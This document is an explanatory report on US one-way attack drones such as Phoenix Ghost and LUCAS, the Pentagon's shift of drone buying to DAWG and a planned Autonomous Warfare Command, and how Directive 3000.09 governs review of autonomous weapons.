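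The Pentagon's contracts required AEVEX to keep quiet about the drones, and Ukraine's forces also said little. When the company presented them at an Army trade show in October 2024, its representative Elizabeth Trammell said it had received "specific permission" to talk. The company confirmed that Phoenix Ghost was a family of drones that included Disruptor, the similar-sized Dominator and the much smaller Atlas. Dagger appeared on a product card at the show, but Newdick and colleagues could not tell whether it belonged to the family. Two months later, Bogaisky's article established that Dagger had been the family's first member. AEVEX said there were more models that it was not ready to reveal.

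### AEVEX's unnamed customers

In March 2026 AEVEX filed to sell shares to the public, which meant publishing financial results it had been able to keep private. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Madison Dearborn-backed defense contractor AEVEX files for US IPO* (2026), the company had delivered 6,200 autonomous systems and had commitments for another 3,900 by the end of 2026. AEVEX also makes surveillance aircraft and sea drones, so the 6,200 is not a count of attack drones or of drones sent to Ukraine. Revenue in 2025 was $432.9 million, most of it from the US government.

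The filing also let outsiders check the company's public claims. In late 2024 Raduenz, then chief executive, expected revenue of $500 million for the year, but the filing reported $392.2 million. Investors still have limited power to demand more information. Defense Daily's *AEVEX Looks To Raise Around $300 Million In IPO* reported that the private equity firm Madison Dearborn would keep about 79 per cent of the votes.

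AEVEX sometimes names its buyers. In October 2025 it won a contract to supply Atlas to the Army, and in May 2026 AEVEX announced an $18.5 million contract from the Air Force for one-way attack drones with 3D-printed parts. After that it became less specific:

| Announced in 2026 | Value | Buyer, as AEVEX described it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | $18.5 million | US Air Force |
| 28 July | $88.1 million | "U.S. government customers" |
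| 20 August | $41 million | "U.S. government customers" |
| 9 September | $20.5 million | "U.S. government customers" |

The three orders from unnamed customers total almost $150 million. In the August release, AEVEX (2026) called the product "one-way attack systems" and did not name a model, a quantity or a delivery date. Army Technology noted most of these omissions in its report on the order. Shephard Media's *August drone digest* (2026) estimated that the August order would buy more than 300 drones. That is up to $137,000 each, about twice the 2024 price of a basic Disruptor, so the estimate implies a more expensive model or substantial support.

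SOCOM could be one of these customers, but the August release contains no evidence of this. It says AEVEX is providing "assets and mission-ready assistance to U.S. forces", so the drones are more likely to be for American use than for Ukraine. AEVEX's September release says the customers will use the drones in both operations and training. "Customers" may mean several agencies, or it may be the company's usual wording. AEVEX had named the Air Force as a buyer only three months before the August order, so it has no general policy of hiding its buyers. Perhaps the later customers refused permission to be named, which the Pentagon's standard contract clause lets them do without giving the public a reason.

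### LUCAS and Task Force Scorpion Strike

LUCAS also began as a copy of an enemy drone, the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack aircraft that Russia has used heavily against Ukraine. The United States obtained a damaged Shahed several years ago, and the American company SpektreWorks designed LUCAS from it, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM launches new suicide drone attack force in Middle East* (2025). LUCAS has a wingspan of about eight feet. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) gives a price of $35,000, about half that of a basic Disruptor, and lists catapults, rocket-assisted rails and vehicles among the ways to launch it.

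On 3 December 2025 CENTCOM announced that a new unit, Task Force Scorpion Strike, had formed the US military's first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. The announcement, *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), linked the unit to an order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given four months earlier to buy and field cheap drones faster. The photographs CENTCOM released date from 23 November, so the drones had reached the region at least ten days before the announcement. The captions do not identify the base.

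The U.S. Department of War said that personnel from Special Operations Command Central, the special operations headquarters for the Middle East, led the effort to build the squadron. According to Small Wars Journal, ABC reported that a joint special operations unit operates the drones. Army Recognition's *U.S. Central Command deploys first combat drone task force* says the task force also includes Air Force drone operators and Army software developers. But a different unit, Task Force 59, operated the LUCAS that the warship USS Santa Barbara launched in the Gulf on 16 December, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025). SOCOM may or may not have bought the drones, since leading the creation of a squadron doesn't necessarily mean paying for its drones.

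The Pentagon now wants to make LUCAS in more places. In November 2026 it gave the robotics company Machina Labs a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build the drones at remote locations, in small factories that fit inside containers (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). The company will develop and qualify a metal airframe for LUCAS-class drones (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*). If this works, units could make replacements near the fighting instead of waiting for shipments. But the contract pays for a demonstration and does not commit the Pentagon to mass production.

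American forces used LUCAS in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Judging whether a $35,000 drone is good value requires at least a count of launches and hits. If air defences shoot down nine out of ten, each drone that gets through costs $350,000, although the defenders may have spent more than that shooting down the other nine.

### Finding the way and choosing the target

AEVEX and CENTCOM both call their drones autonomous, but the word can mean two different things. Suppose a Ukrainian officer picks a fuel depot 300 miles away as the target for a Disruptor, and the crew loads the depot's position and a route into the drone. After launch, the drone has to work out where it is, correct for wind and follow the route. It can use satellite navigation until jamming interferes. AEVEX says on its website, as quoted by Newdick and colleagues, that its loitering munitions can then navigate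 with a camera and software that recognise landmarks.

This is automated navigation. The software may recognise a bend in a river, but a person has already decided what the drone will attack. Target selection is automated when the software picks out an object that no person has singled out, such as one lorry among several on a road. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that flies itself to a depot chosen by an officer is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it needs no help on the way.

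The evidence suggests that the Phoenix Ghost drones Ukraine was using by late 2024 had automated navigation. Bogaisky writes that Disruptor and Dominator fly pre-programmed routes and can strike only stationary targets. They can carry a warhead that bursts over troops at a staging area, and TWZ's *Warheads In Phoenix Ghost Kamikaze Drones Blast Straight Down* describes it firing downwards as the drone passes overhead. Such a warhead can go off at a preset point, so it does not require software that recognises soldiers.

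With so little official information in 2022, outsiders imagined a more sophisticated weapon than the one the factory was making from mailing tubes. Kirby compared Phoenix Ghost to the Switchblade, a small loitering munition, but said their capabilities were not exactly the same. *The Phoenix Ghost, a Secretive 'Suicide Drone' Developed in California* (Robbins, 2022) quoted defense analysts as saying that it would apparently loiter in the sky.

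AEVEX also makes much bigger claims on its website, where it says that its loitering munitions automatically detect and identify threats and can "navigate, make decisions, and complete missions without direct intervention". This may describe what some models can do with optional sensors, or software that reports what it finds and leaves the choice to a person. The claims do not establish that any model in service selects its own targets, though Bogaisky's description does not rule out that models AEVEX has not revealed do so.

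The timing of the human decision also matters, because a person may choose the target hours before the drone reaches it. A Disruptor with the standard engine can fly for 4.5 hours and cover at least 372 miles, and a version with a more efficient engine can stay up for more than 11 hours. If a bus stops beside the fuel depot two hours after launch, a drone that only follows a route will not detect it. AEVEX can fit cameras and radio links that let an operator look again and intervene, but the links may not work far behind enemy lines or under jamming. A drone without target recognition can therefore still endanger bystanders, because nobody is looking at the target when it arrives.

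Moving targets create the strongest pressure for automated selection. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, October 2026) describes an Army vision of launching long-range attack drones at targets such as enemy warships. A Disruptor can fly for 4.5 hours, in which time a ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 100 miles, so the position that the crew loaded before launch would be useless. Someone could radio new positions to the drone, or the drone could fly to the right patch of sea and look for a ship itself. In the second case, it matters whether the drone looks for one particular ship or for anything that resembles a warship. AEVEX bought a navigation and autonomy company, Veth Research Associates, in October 2024, partly so that its drones could find targets over open ocean.

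CENTCOM's announcement described LUCAS drones as "designed to operate autonomously", a phrase that Israel National News and others repeated. The phrase could describe a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, as the basic Shahed-136 does, or one that hunts for radars on its own. LUCAS takes its shape from the Shahed and may well use the same simpler method, but that is an inference from its ancestry. Military Times adds that the drones can manoeuvre in swarms, which doesn't show whether they select their own targets. Drones in a swarm can keep their distance from one another and arrive together while each flies to a target that a person has assigned. If the swarm's software instead divides up whatever it finds, it is selecting targets.

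### Gains from secrecy and from publicity

The best argument for keeping Phoenix Ghost secret was the safety of the people who made it. The government warned of Russian efforts to locate arms suppliers and their employees, and AEVEX prepared for such efforts.

Bogaisky reports the warning without saying who gave it, so the government's involvement is an inference. The factory in Tampa has no sign, and workers remove identifying marks from components and wipe fingerprints and DNA off each drone. These sensible precautions protected the factory and its staff more than the company's identity, since newspapers had named AEVEX as the maker in April 2022.

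Secrecy may also have helped on the battlefield for a time. A Russian air defence crew that does not know a drone's size, speed or range will find it harder to decide what to fire at it. AEVEX staff say that even the Daggers Russia shot down were useful, because a $49,000 drone could draw a missile worth $500,000. This is the manufacturer's own account, and it does not separate the effect of secrecy from that of a low price. Any advantage from secrecy was temporary, because Russia could examine wrecks, just as Americans had examined the enemy drone that led to Dagger. By the time AEVEX discussed Dagger openly, Ukraine no longer needed it.

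Secrecy probably had a diplomatic benefit too. In summer 2024 pictures appeared of a drone that looked like a Dominator and had reportedly come down in Russia, at a time when Washington restricted Ukraine's use of American weapons there. Newdick and colleagues note that it could have been a Ukrainian copy or strayed off course. As long as nobody had officially said what a Phoenix Ghost looked like, Washington was under less pressure to explain. By that October, Trammell said, AEVEX was trying to advertise the drones for other large programmes, which gave the company its own reason to speak.

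Publicity was part of the plan for LUCAS, because a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said that the task force "sets the conditions for using innovation as a deterrent", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Establishes Task Force to Employ One-Way-Attack Drones in Middle East* (2025). To deter Iran, the United States had to convince its leaders that the drones added something to the American aircraft and missiles already in the region, and the plausible addition was quantity. Iran knew from its own Shaheds how large numbers of cheap drones can wear down air defences.

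There is little evidence that the announcement deterred anyone. Less than three months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at targets around the Gulf, including Kuwait's airport. Iran did not start the war, so the outbreak does not prove that deterrence failed. The presence of LUCAS did not stop Iran from hitting back, but nobody can tell whether Iran would have fired more without it.

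Publicity is easier to justify as a signal to industry. Companies invest in factories when they expect orders, and public announcements help them and their investors judge how many to expect. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, which aims to expand American drone production, openly uses announcements this way. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials reviewed warheads for small drones from 17 suppliers and published the names of the five winners. The cash prize was only $10,000, but the Pentagon will recommend the winning designs to drone makers as "preferred munitions", which could be worth far more. LUCAS may have a similar effect on demand, although the Machina contract alone is too small to prove it.

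Through publicity, people learned more about LUCAS in its first month than they had about Phoenix Ghost in two years, including its appearance, origin and launch methods. These are also the facts that impress an enemy or attract a supplier. An admiral who wants to deter Iran has little reason to explain how often the drone misses or how its software behaves when it loses its radio link. Publishing a price and a photograph does not oblige CENTCOM to publish test results or investigate civilian deaths in public, so other rules would have to require disclosure on those subjects. For civilian harm, the most useful facts would be who approved each target, how long before impact they approved it, and whether anyone checked the target again.

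Some information about flights also gets out by accident. In September 2026 a Florida fishing boat returned from a charter trip with a drone that looked like an Air Force LUCAS, according to *What a catch! Florida fishing boat reels in UAS resembling LUCAS drone* (Stassis, 2026). It may have come from a test over the water. An enemy that recovers a LUCAS can take it apart and copy it, as SpektreWorks did with the Shahed.

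## From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command: mass drone buying under SOCOM

The Pentagon wants cheap drones like LUCAS in far larger numbers than one squadron could use. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, pledging to field thousands of affordable drones within two years and to learn how to buy such weapons faster. In late 2025 the Pentagon transferred Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under SOCOM. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. The Pentagon's funding requests rose from $500 million for Replicator in 2025 to about $54.6 billion for DAWG in 2027, but it published less about the drones themselves.

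### A public target and a secret count

Hicks's main concern was China, which could build ships, submarines, missiles and drones all at once. American troops often waited more than ten years for equipment after a contract was signed, according to Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, ran Replicator and looked for "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose.

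The Pentagon made the target and the deadline public. In 2024 it also named some of the weapons it had picked, including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 loitering munitions, but it classified others, including some uncrewed boats. It has also kept the number delivered classified, so outsiders cannot measure progress against the target. In January 2025 senior officials told Robertson that the programme was on schedule. The deadline passed that August, and in November The Washington Times (2025) reported that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds of drones.

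The Pentagon had a plausible military reason to hide the count. Replicator's drones were mainly for the Pacific, and a Chinese planner who knew how many there were could estimate how many interceptors to prepare. But secrecy also spares officials embarrassment if they miss a public target, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. The Pentagon could have disclosed only whether deliveries had passed 2,000, the smallest number that "thousands" can reasonably mean, and still protected most of the information.

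The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* blames the shortfall partly on the drones, which had persistent technical faults, fitted poorly with existing command systems and cost too much to make in quantity. Some candidates were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money that Congress had approved for other purposes. Lawmakers complained that they could not see the long-term costs. The Washington Times adds that disputes over control slowed the work and that some large defence companies thought the Defense Innovation Unit favoured Silicon Valley start-ups.

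A new owner could solve the budget problem and perhaps settle the turf wars. It could not by itself make an unfinished drone work.

### Why the programme moved to SOCOM

After The Washington Times published its article on Replicator's results, the Pentagon sent the paper a statement confirming that the whole portfolio had moved to DAWG, whose director was Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, SOCOM's vice-commander. The Pentagon said the move was a way to "ensure rapid procurement and fielding of various drone capabilities". It also described Replicator as an example of how it used to bypass its own buying system, which Hegseth wanted to reform so that nobody would need to bypass it.

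SOCOM could offer its own authority to buy equipment and experienced users. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director by March 2026, described the method at a Senate hearing that month. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), DAWG's engineers work beside operators and solve problems with them as they arise. The operators then develop the tactics, and the services train everyone else. Marks also credited "expanded acquisition authorities" from Congress but did not describe them in his opening statement.

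This arrangement should help DAWG find faults early. But SOCOM has bought quickly largely because its programmes were small, and it would lose that advantage if it bought drones for the whole military. Two former defence officials told The Washington Times that DAWG risked repeating problems that Replicator's staff had already worked through. One warned that traditional contractors often cannot increase production quickly, while companies with venture capital can. Both spoke anonymously and may have been defending their colleagues' work.

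DAWG also disclosed less than Replicator, which had at least named some of its drones. At the hearing, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, said DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. When another senator asked about the long distances in the Pacific, Marks replied that the military needed drones that could fly much farther than current designs, and offered to continue in a classified setting. Six months later he told an industry conference that "all of our systems are all classified", according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'*.

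### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That ratio somewhat overstates the increase because, as Marks told senators, DAWG was also using money from a separate spending law passed in 2025. The 2027 request for DAWG was nearly three-quarters of the roughly $74 billion the Pentagon sought for drones and counter-drone systems, a total given in Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

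News reports give DAWG's request as either $53.6 billion or $54.6 billion. The larger figure is the total. It includes about $1 billion in the base budget, which Congress funds through annual appropriations bills. The remaining $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, on top of $1.15 trillion in the base budget. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that the Pentagon had sought DAWG's funding this way partly because it gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. He also said reconciliation suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

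The same flexibility gives legislators less detail and control. In an annual appropriations bill, DAWG's money would have a budget line with a written justification. The committees could cut that line, withhold part of the money until the Pentagon delivered a plan, or reconsider the whole programme a year later. A reconciliation law often gives little more than a sum, a short statement of purpose and an expiry date. For example, Wicker said the 2025 law set aside $2.5 billion for "a range of small drones". Senate rules also let members strike provisions that have no direct effect on the budget from reconciliation bills, which makes it hard to attach reporting requirements.

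A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that DAWG would have had up to five years to spend the reconciliation money. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion would be $10.7 billion a year, about 47 times DAWG's 2026 budget. Congress could still hold hearings, but it would have given up the yearly funding vote it usually relies on to get officials to answer its questions.

The request also left unclear how much of the money would buy weapons. The Pentagon listed the money as research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources, told reporters that such funding can buy equipment but does not typically buy large quantities of any one item. However, the official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the $53.6 billion would cover procurement, operations, training and maintenance, and that DAWG would emphasise these in the first years. These two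 accounts are not enough to work out how many drones the country would get.

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the Pentagon's wider use of reconciliation. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money does not give industry a steady signal to invest. When Congress misses its deadline and temporarily extends the previous year's budget, the extension does not cover programmes funded through reconciliation. The committee also found that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money to contracts and other obligations. That figure covers much more than drones, but it undermines the argument that reconciliation is a faster way to equip the military.

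### What Congress has granted

In September 2026 Marks, by then a lieutenant general and SOCOM's vice-commander as well as DAWG's director, said he did not know whether DAWG would get the full request. He was most concerned that it would get nothing and lose the momentum of its first year.

The $53.6 billion now looks out of reach. In July the House adopted a plan for a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, far below the $350 billion the administration wanted. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November midterm elections. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full package before Democrats took control of Congress in January. A week later Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers,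 the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Rogers thought any surviving bill would have to be much smaller and cover the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Such a bill would probably leave little for DAWG.

DAWG's $1 billion in the base budget has better prospects. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* includes the full amount, and the committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). In November Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the base budget, with drones among their priorities. Some of that could go to DAWG, but the Senate committee's summary of its additions gives no separate figure for the group. The Senate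 committee's total almost exactly matches the president's base budget request, so extra money for drones has to come from other programmes.

The Senate committee published its bill seven weeks into the fiscal year, when Congress had not yet passed a full-year defence budget. Appropriators had expected such a delay since the summer, according to *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026). Under a temporary extension, DAWG would normally keep spending at its 2026 rate, about $19 million a month. A full $1 billion would be less than 2 per cent of the original request but more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget.

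In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on cheap drones if reconciliation failed (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Large transfers of this kind generally need the agreement of the congressional committees, and the conventional weapons have supporters on those committees too.

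### A command with powers like a military service

While Congress argued over DAWG's funding, plans for a permanent drone organisation became more ambitious. In spring 2026 the Pentagon intended to create a sub-unified command, a headquarters under an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a separate combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. It would have special powers to test weapons and limited powers to buy them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

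Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on 30 September, with a target start date of 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities". Like SOCOM, it would apparently combine the work of a combatant command with some of a military service's, such as training and equipping forces. Hegseth said the new command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". He also announced that each service would introduce new career specialties for people who operate autonomous systems.

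A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, Replicator's original home. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft at a special operations unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior commanders a one-page memo with their deadlines. DefenseScoop obtained a copy, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to discuss the proposed buying and service-like powers with Congress by 31 December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. AutoWarCom is to reach initial operational capability, meaning it can do a basic version of its job, by 1 October 2027. If Congress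 does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

Hegseth could probably assign staff to the project, order the services to cooperate and let its leaders use the Pentagon's existing buying powers. He did something similar in November, when he strengthened SOCOM's civilian supervisor as far as he could without Congress. But he can delegate only powers that already exist, and a new unified combatant command requires a statute, Vincent notes. Nor can he use delegation to provide money that Congress has not approved. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that AutoWarCom's start-up funds were also supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill.

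Delegation would still weaken congressional oversight. If AutoWarCom needs a new law, legislators can attach conditions to it, such as an annual public report, a spending limit or a civilian official with power over the command's purchases. If Hegseth sets up most of the command under existing powers, legislators will have to add those conditions after the staff and contracts are in place.

### Who answers for what

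DAWG was supposed to unify the Pentagon's drone work, but by autumn 2026 several other organisations shared it.

| Organisation | Main job | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG | Larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats | Lieutenant General Marks, who is also SOCOM's vice-commander |
| Drone Dominance | Mass purchases of small attack drones | Travis Metz, programme manager at the March hearing |
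| Joint Interagency Task Force 401 | Defences against drones | Brigadier General Matt Ross, as of March |
| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Offensive and defensive uncrewed systems | A new post that Hegseth ordered in mid-2026 |
| Southern Command's autonomous unit | Operations in Latin America and the Caribbean | General Donovan, as head of Southern Command |
| Project Agincourt | Preparing AutoWarCom | West and Strasiser |

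The portfolio manager's responsibilities (Williams 2026, *Under new management*) appear to overlap with DAWG's, since both deal with offensive drones. Southern Command's autonomous unit adds another overlap. Donovan, DAWG's first director, ordered the unit's creation in April 2026 after becoming head of Southern Command (Stassis 2026, *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit*). A spokesperson told Task & Purpose that DAWG's resources would enable the unit to carry out its missions.

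If a drone supplied by DAWG repeatedly loses its way over the Caribbean, several offices may share responsibility. DAWG may have chosen the model, the portfolio manager may oversee the programme, one of the services may have trained the crew and Donovan's unit may be flying it. Each could reasonably refer a senator's questions to another office. AutoWarCom might simplify this if it absorbed the other organisations, but the Pentagon also plans a separate component in each service (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the existing bodies also remain, AutoWarCom will add to the confusion. Vincent's account of the November memo does not mention DAWG's future.

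### Arguments over concentrated buying

Replicator's troubles are a good argument for giving one organisation its own budget and clear responsibility for results. A single buyer can place larger orders, and Congress knows which general to question if deliveries are late. It can also set common standards, which nobody has the authority to do if every unit buys its own drones. Marks visited an exercise in Alabama where a Special Forces group was using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and heard that the military needed to pick one or two.

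Large, predictable orders may also reduce prices. At the March hearing West said the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for small drones comparable to ones that adversaries bought for about $500. Metz said Drone Dominance would soon order 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, a total of $150 million, and aimed to pay less than $2,000 each by the end of the programme. The order and the target price were still plans, and these drones are much simpler than any that could cross long distances in the Pacific.

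Metz discussed these prices and quantities publicly at the same hearing where Marks offered to discuss DAWG's work in a classified setting. DAWG probably has better reasons for secrecy, because the range of a long-distance weapon could reveal where the United States plans to launch it. That reason does not obviously apply to every price or approximate quantity. DAWG could get most of the benefits of mass buying without classifying everything it buys.

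Some of the objections to concentrating drone buying are practical. According to Defense One's commentary, DAWG lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to spend $54.6 billion in a year, which is one reason the Pentagon wanted up to five years. A central buyer may also be too far from the people who need the equipment. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued in an article carried by Common Dreams that many future drones will be part of a soldier's personal kit and do not suit centralised control. The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) warned that the Senate's proposed command would complicate the development, purchase and use of every service's uncrewed systems. The association speaks for the Air Force and Space Force community, which stands to lose control of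 some programmes, but its concern is reasonable because an uncrewed jet that flies beside fighters has more in common with them than with an infantry squad's quadcopter.

When a service buys a weapon for a combatant command, the commander has good reason to complain if it works badly. Marks, however, directs DAWG and is also second in command at SOCOM, whose units may use what DAWG buys. Having buyers and users in one chain of command may help his engineers hear about faults sooner, but it also gives officers who chose a drone a reason to play down its failures to outsiders. Because the systems are classified, the public has no delivery figures or test results with which to check what those officers say.

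Two senior civilians, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg and Michael, were working with DAWG's director in late 2025, according to The Washington Times. But GAO found in 2026 that the civilian office that supervises SOCOM could not oversee it effectively. The command that the Senate committee proposed would also have its own testing powers, so the same commander could buy the drones, judge whether they work and use them in combat.

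## Directive 3000.09: how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

If the same commander can buy a drone, judge whether it works and send it into combat, any independent check on its autonomy has to come from above. Directive 3000.09 provides one by requiring three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a procedure known as senior review. SOCOM has to follow the Directive, as the Army and Navy do, and there is no exception for classified programmes. There are exceptions based on what a weapon does, which could cover several of the drones that special operations forces buy.

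The current text dates from January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, describes it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a permanent working group to help officials apply the rules, but Breaking Defense reported that it put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

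### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase, so the rule's effect depends largely on how officials interpret it.

Judgment is broader than control. The commander of the small team in the mountain valley, for example, might learn from several nights of surveillance that only the enemy's rocket launchers use a certain road after dark, and then send a drone to attack any launcher of that model on the road for the next 20 minutes. Software would select the launcher, but the commander would already have judged the place, the time and the risk to civilians. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary. A ship under missile attack may need only a person who switches the defences on,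 while the same arrangement over a busy town would be hard to justify. The rule concerns what the weapon's design allows, and a separate clause requires those who use the weapon to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

The Directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, and much of its text explains how officials may approve them. It also does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in it. It does require a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get new input from the operator. If the drone over the road had found no launcher after 20 minutes, it would have to stop looking or go back to its operator.

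A Pentagon official described the policy differently in June 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in the Directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the Directive. The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon and answers for the result, since the same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. But "in the loop" usually means that a person selects each target, and the American military has had weapons that can work without that for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot.

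### The two approvals

If SOCOM wants the fully autonomous version of the valley drone, which nobody can call back, it must design the drone to meet the rules, test it, arrange a legal review and submit it for both approvals. The SOCOM commander has the same duties under the Directive as the civilian secretary of a military service.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
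| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, training and tactics have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
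| Failures and bystanders | The design limits failures, and the planned use accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety features are in place, and staff will monitor for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The legal review covers the weapon and its intended use. Lawyers check that buying it is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They cannot approve future strikes, and a crew can still break the law with a lawful weapon.

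Engineers first verify that the weapon's hardware and software meet the specifications. Testers then try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who might jam it, hide from it or use decoys, and they look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it does something wrong. The Directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, because a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. Reviewers therefore have to decide how many attacks in a hundred they would accept hitting the wrong vehicle, and the number may differ between an empty desert and a main road.

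These testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so a prototype bought under an other transaction agreement must meet them too. The timing of the approvals is less clear. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review. If a company designs a drone with its own money and offers SOCOM a finished product, there may be no Pentagon development decision to review, and only the fielding approval would apply. This is an inference from the definitions, but it fits how young weapons companies like to work.

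Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". On a plain reading, Roadrunner's reported "combat evaluation" was operational use, but an official who wanted to move quickly could call it a test.

### Changes after approval

A weapon can lose its approval after a software update. After initial operational testing, staff must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. They should use automated tests and simulation where they can, and test any new operating state, such as a mode in which a drone keeps searching after it loses its radio link.

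A changed weapon also needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. If an update allowed the valley drone to attack supply lorries as well as launchers, it would probably need a new review. An update that only helped it recognise launchers in fog might not require one. The Directive does not define "substantially", and drone software can change far more often than three senior officials could reasonably meet.

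An update can also turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. The Directive treats the result as a new autonomous weapon, so it is not exempt from review just because the earlier version was.

### The waiver, and who decides that a review is needed

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. The SOCOM commander cannot apply directly, because the request has to come from the vice chairman or one of the under secretaries involved in the reviews. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the criteria that go with them, but the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. The Directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to publish the decision. However, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision on notifying Congress.

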